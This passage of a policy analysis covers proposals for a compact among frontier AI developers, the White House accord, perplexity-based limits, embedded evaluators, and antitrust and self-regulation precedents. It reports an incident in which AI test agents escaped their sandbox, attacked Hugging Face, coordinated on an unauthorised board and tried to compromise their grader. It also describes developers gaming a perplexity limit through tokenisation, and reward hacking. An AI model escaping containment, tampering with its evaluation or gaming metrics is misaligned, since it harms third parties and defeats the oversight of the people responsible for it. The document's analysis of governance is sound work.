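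The conditional treaty would give legal powers to the safety institutes. The institutes' own meetings would then be the most important place to agree on how to test models, because a test result could stop a company's training run. The summits could still commission scientific reports and involve countries that have no institute. Certification would similarly move the work on safety standards to the new organisation and leave the rest to the summits.

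O'Keefe's coalition could compete with the summits on more subjects than any of these. It would regulate frontier models and offer poorer countries computing power, access to models and money. Amodei's version would cover many of the same subjects. The New Delhi declaration dealt with access through voluntary platforms, which would look weak beside a coalition that supplied chips. But O'Keefe also wants to build on the summits, using the Seoul Declaration and the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley to reach a shared view of the risks. And if China remained outside the coalition, members would still need a forum where they could meet it.

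A middle-power coalition would not change the summits' work at first. It might even make the summits more important, since its members would need a place to recruit other governments and put pressure on the United States and China.

Broad forums could also help governments prepare for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments use the UN's Global Dialogue for informal talks on draft agreements, without having to take official positions. Countries outside the two leading powers could then influence a text before an emergency, when the United States and China might have only days to agree on one.

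## Proposals for a compact among frontier developers

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for common limits on their own work. A frontier-developer compact is an agreement among such companies on safety rules or limits, whether or not it is legally enforceable. It would need far fewer signatures than a treaty, and a handful of companies could cover most frontier training. But the companies compete for the same customers, and US antitrust law may forbid the promises that would matter most.

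### From an escaped test to a White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of the agents escaped the isolated test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for answers to the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on the next generation of models.

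Soon afterwards, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google believed deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis.

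On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first two steps depend mainly on companies, whereas Amodei's earlier plan for a coalition of democracies was addressed to states.

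Amodei argued for acting now because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day.

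Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied without endorsing the proposal. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. That incentive protects customers better than it protects others, such as Hugging Face, whose harm did not come from a product it had bought.

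Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They accepted its four layers of control, which range from internal safeguards to board oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the safeguards must monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The companies must also make sure their models do not break into other systems. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

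The accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it, so it is not yet a pacing agreement. It also has no penalties. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which usually handles companies' misleading promises to consumers.

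The companies and the administration set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their safeguards by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January as well. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines are still useful because outsiders can find out by February whether the companies have kept their promises.

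### Calls for common limits

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit to how powerful their models may become, and on what they must achieve before going past it. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were following similar standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

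On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law instead of an agreement between companies. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, requiring a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. The government would also have a role in pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

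Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that it also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It reassigned more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). Dima also reports that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. A rule for everyone would leave the order roughly as it was, which is the main reason for wanting a compact or a law.

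The Dumfries House Principles, which developers signed in early December, are much more general. King Charles III had invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted the text. Signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They agreed on ten principles, including human control, fairness, protection of the environment, and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles set no limits that a company could be shown to have exceeded, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding.

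### What perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, or token, in an enormous collection of writing and code. They call this stage pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts tokens in a text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also known as the loss:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a test text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their mean, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. Lower scores are better. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would score 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

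In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's scores on a sample of its own code.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
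| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

*The second and third columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is a geometric mean.*

Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as perplexity falls, although nobody can predict which ones will appear at which score. Ordinary tests stop being informative once models get almost everything right, but perplexity would still be useful. The first limit might apply until developers had a replacement for their current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. As Mint pointed out, Pachocki did not say what this limit should be or when it would take effect.

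A perplexity limit would also catch some progress that a limit on computing power would miss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once follow the frontier by tracking chips and energy, because larger training runs predictably produced better models. Better methods have weakened this link. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, so a limit at that level would not have affected them.

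### Why a perplexity limit could fail

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, write code and act as an agent. The model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's scores in reply to Pachocki and warned that perplexity does not reflect this later training. Kaplan compared perplexity with an index that combines many tests of ability.

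| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Approximate figures for OpenAI's models. Source: IT之家.*

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the same problem over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress.

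Developers could also game the limit. They normally want a low score, but under a limit they would have a reason to make their models look worse. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic objects that a developer can shift the score by changing how it organises training or formats the test.

The way a model divides text into tokens gives a simple example. Suppose the minimum score is 0.80, and a model's values of −ln(p) over a test passage add up to 76. If the passage has 100 tokens, the model scores 0.76 and fails. If the developer uses longer tokens, so that the same passage has 90, the model scores 0.84 and passes, even though its knowledge of the passage has not changed.

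Dividing the total by the length of the passage in bytes would close this loophole, because the number of bytes is the same however the text is divided. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested such a measure after publishing a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's model MAI-2. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Other companies would need a common test that none of them had seen, and an independent body would have to keep it secret.

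A limit on pretraining could cause problems even with fair measurement. Kaplan argues that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach an agent to seek a high score by cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to get into the system that graded them.

Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, tests of how well models evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before developers use a new model internally. These would cover more of the danger than a single number, but would also give negotiators more to argue about. Pachocki had himself listed the neglect of later training as a weakness and suggested using perplexity alongside other measurements, so the two companies are closer than a dispute over one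 number suggests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one or whether it uses the model in its own research. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a means of verification. They would work for an independent organisation but have access similar to that of the AI company's employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, however, while an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

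In a trial from August to October 2026, staff of the testing organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, according to the German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

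OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with the company. In a review of Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz praised both companies' commitments but reported that neither had given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

A compact could work even if its members published less than METR wanted, because they mainly need to know whether their rivals are complying. The same evaluators could visit every member and report only whether it had stayed within the limits, without revealing its methods. The public would still have to trust the evaluators.

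As with treaties, detection deters a breach only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a limit is worth $3 billion to a developer. If the only consequence is bad publicity that costs it $500 million, the developer gains from breaking the limit even if evaluators are certain to catch it.

### How chemical and nuclear companies regulated themselves

Two American industries set up their own safety programmes after disasters in the late 1970s and 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical industry association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and transport that every member had to adopt. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside audits or expel companies that broke the codes.

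In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic emissions to test whether the programme worked. They followed about 3,600 factories belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to protect their reputation without changing much, because nobody punished them.

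Members and non-members may have differed in ways that the emissions data don't show. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001, and found that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the programme. In separate work, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. An accident costs the company money and damages its industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary AI compact might similarly do more to prevent embarrassing escapes than to slow profitable research.

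Nuclear power companies had better results. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. All American nuclear operators belong to it. Teams of inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. Company heads learn one another's ratings at a private meeting. The industry's insurer requires membership and uses the ratings when it sets premiums.

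James Ellis, then INPO's president, told a US government commission in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, because government rules also became stricter after the accident, and operators gained experience and earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known account of how this peer pressure worked. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it became much more effective once the government regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the company's two most senior executives left within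 months.

INPO had an advantage that an AI compact would lack. At the time, most of its members sold electricity in protected local markets, so they lost little by helping one another. They also knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share this concern to some extent, as the reaction to the Hugging Face incident showed, but a developer that slows down can quickly lose customers to another member.

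### Rivals that agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that even a compelling safety reason would then be unlikely to make it legal.

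The National Society of Professional Engineers once told its members not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that an association can't defend a ban on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks this case may prevent regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

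The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies promise. Agreeing to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be safer than agreeing to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told reporters that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by emphasising the slowdown instead of shared safety methods, which might have slowed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, sees the law as less of an obstacle. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition, so agreements with that purpose are legal.

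An AI compact could cause harm if its minimum safety standard became the most that any member would do. In a similar case among carmakers, the European Commission fined several companies about $1 billion, according to Clubic, because they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more than the law required.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" because an exemption combined with regulation could protect established companies from new ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it a pretext for a cartel. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC under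 President Biden, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, saw no need for an exemption. Opposition from officials of both parties makes an exemption unlikely soon.

The same officials allowed for narrower cooperation. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and they could publish similar guidance on AI incidents and dangerous flaws. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which officials say whether they would challenge a planned agreement. Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted such guidance.

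Companies have had less general guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines, according to aicentral in *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September 2026 the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety, but such guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google already face one, filed six days after Amodei's first essay, over an alleged pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*.

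### Contracts, published audits, insurers and laws

The companies could sign a contract under which an arbitrator orders a payment for any breach. A company would struggle to prove how much it had lost when a rival trained a model too early, so each company might deposit a fixed sum in advance. Such a contract would be the most direct way to make a compact binding, and the riskiest under antitrust law. It would be written evidence of an agreement between competitors, and American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

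Publishing a promise can give it some legal force without a contract. The FTC can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus. These risks make companies write more carefully. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

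The White House accord requires auditors to report to a committee of the company's board, not to the public. If the companies also published a short statement of each audit's result, customers and insurers could act on it. Evidence from Responsible Care suggests that publication would matter, since companies gained a reputation for safety just by joining that program. INPO changed conduct while keeping its ratings confidential, but it had the backing of a strict regulator and an insurer.

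Insurance could become more important for AI because of lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had no independent audit, or charge it more. However, a very large company can choose to bear its own losses, and insurers have little data for pricing a rare catastrophe. Banks and governments could also buy only from developers that had passed an audit. That would be effective if enough of them did it, and it would not require any agreement among the developers.

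A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. It would also bind developers that refused to join a compact. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts that required risk reports would constrain a developer that only wanted to satisfy the letter of the law. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy.

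President Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive". The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority, which may improve the chances of a bill. Bill Gates has asked the incoming Congress for a separate AI regulator. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have duties backed by law, so an American law could build on those duties.

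### Chinese developers, open models and the public

The six companies behind the White House accord include the best-known American frontier developers. Since most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, a compact with the same members could have high coverage, though it would have none in China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would be less damaging than it seems, because Chinese developers would then have less American work to learn from. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow that work closely. They learn from American models' answers, published research and proven methods.

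ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would probably use up only part of the American lead. Delaying only the release of models might preserve the lead or even widen it. These estimates support a short slowdown better than an indefinite one. If the purpose were to prevent a dangerous ability from appearing anywhere, Chinese developers would eventually have to accept the limits as well.

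Models that anyone can download are another gap. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether their developers would accept a perplexity limit. A developer can't recall such a model after releasing it, and anyone with enough computing power can give it further training that no evaluator will see. Despite its weaknesses, a limit on pretraining has one advantage here: it applies before the model leaves the company.

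The public is not a party to any of these agreements. Trump signed the White House accord as an elected president, but no other government signed it, and nobody represented the people whose work or security the models might affect. Smaller developers did not help write it. A compact could protect the public from a dangerous race and still favour its members, for instance by requiring audits that only large companies can afford.

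### Would the summits lose their purpose?

A compact could leave the summits with little to do on frontier safety. The summits' clearest effects on companies came from the safety pledge at Seoul in 2024, but developers made their main promises of 2026 at the White House and at the invitation of a king. The signatories of the White House accord now plan to meet regularly to set standards, and their first deadlines fall months before the Geneva summit in June 2027. If they also agree on a perplexity limit and a common auditing method, governments at Geneva could welcome those decisions but would have little chance to change them. Company leaders might still attend, but only to announce decisions they had already made.

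The compact would displace the summits on only one subject, frontier risk. The New Delhi summit had already left that subject out of its declaration, so the compact would mainly prevent the summits from taking it up again. Neither the White House accord nor the proposed limits cover skills and access to AI, which now make up most of the summits' agenda.

One argument that a compact would need the summits is that its members lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Altman and Brockman wrote that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Governments outside the United States have little reason to accept an answer from six American companies, particularly if it also protects those companies' position. A summit could include governments whose citizens would live with the result, as well as Chinese developers, one of which signed the Seoul pledge alongside American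 companies. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government mediation or relief from antitrust law, although only American authorities could grant relief from American law.

The history of nuclear power gives this argument some support. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises peer inspections much as INPO does. Governments continued to negotiate safety treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The association did not displace the agency, because operators could share practical experience but only states could accept legal duties. However, the agency was a permanent organisation with a treaty, inspectors and a budget, and the AI summits have none of these.

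Developers could also seek public approval from Congress, the EU or the UN's Global Dialogue, so their need for legitimacy does not guarantee the summits a role. The summits would have a stronger claim to one if they did something for the compact that those bodies could not easily do. For example, the hosts of the Geneva summit could ask all the signatories of the Seoul pledge and the White House accord to present their first audit results to the governments there, and invite Chinese developers to do the same. Under the accord's deadlines, its six companies should have auditors by then.
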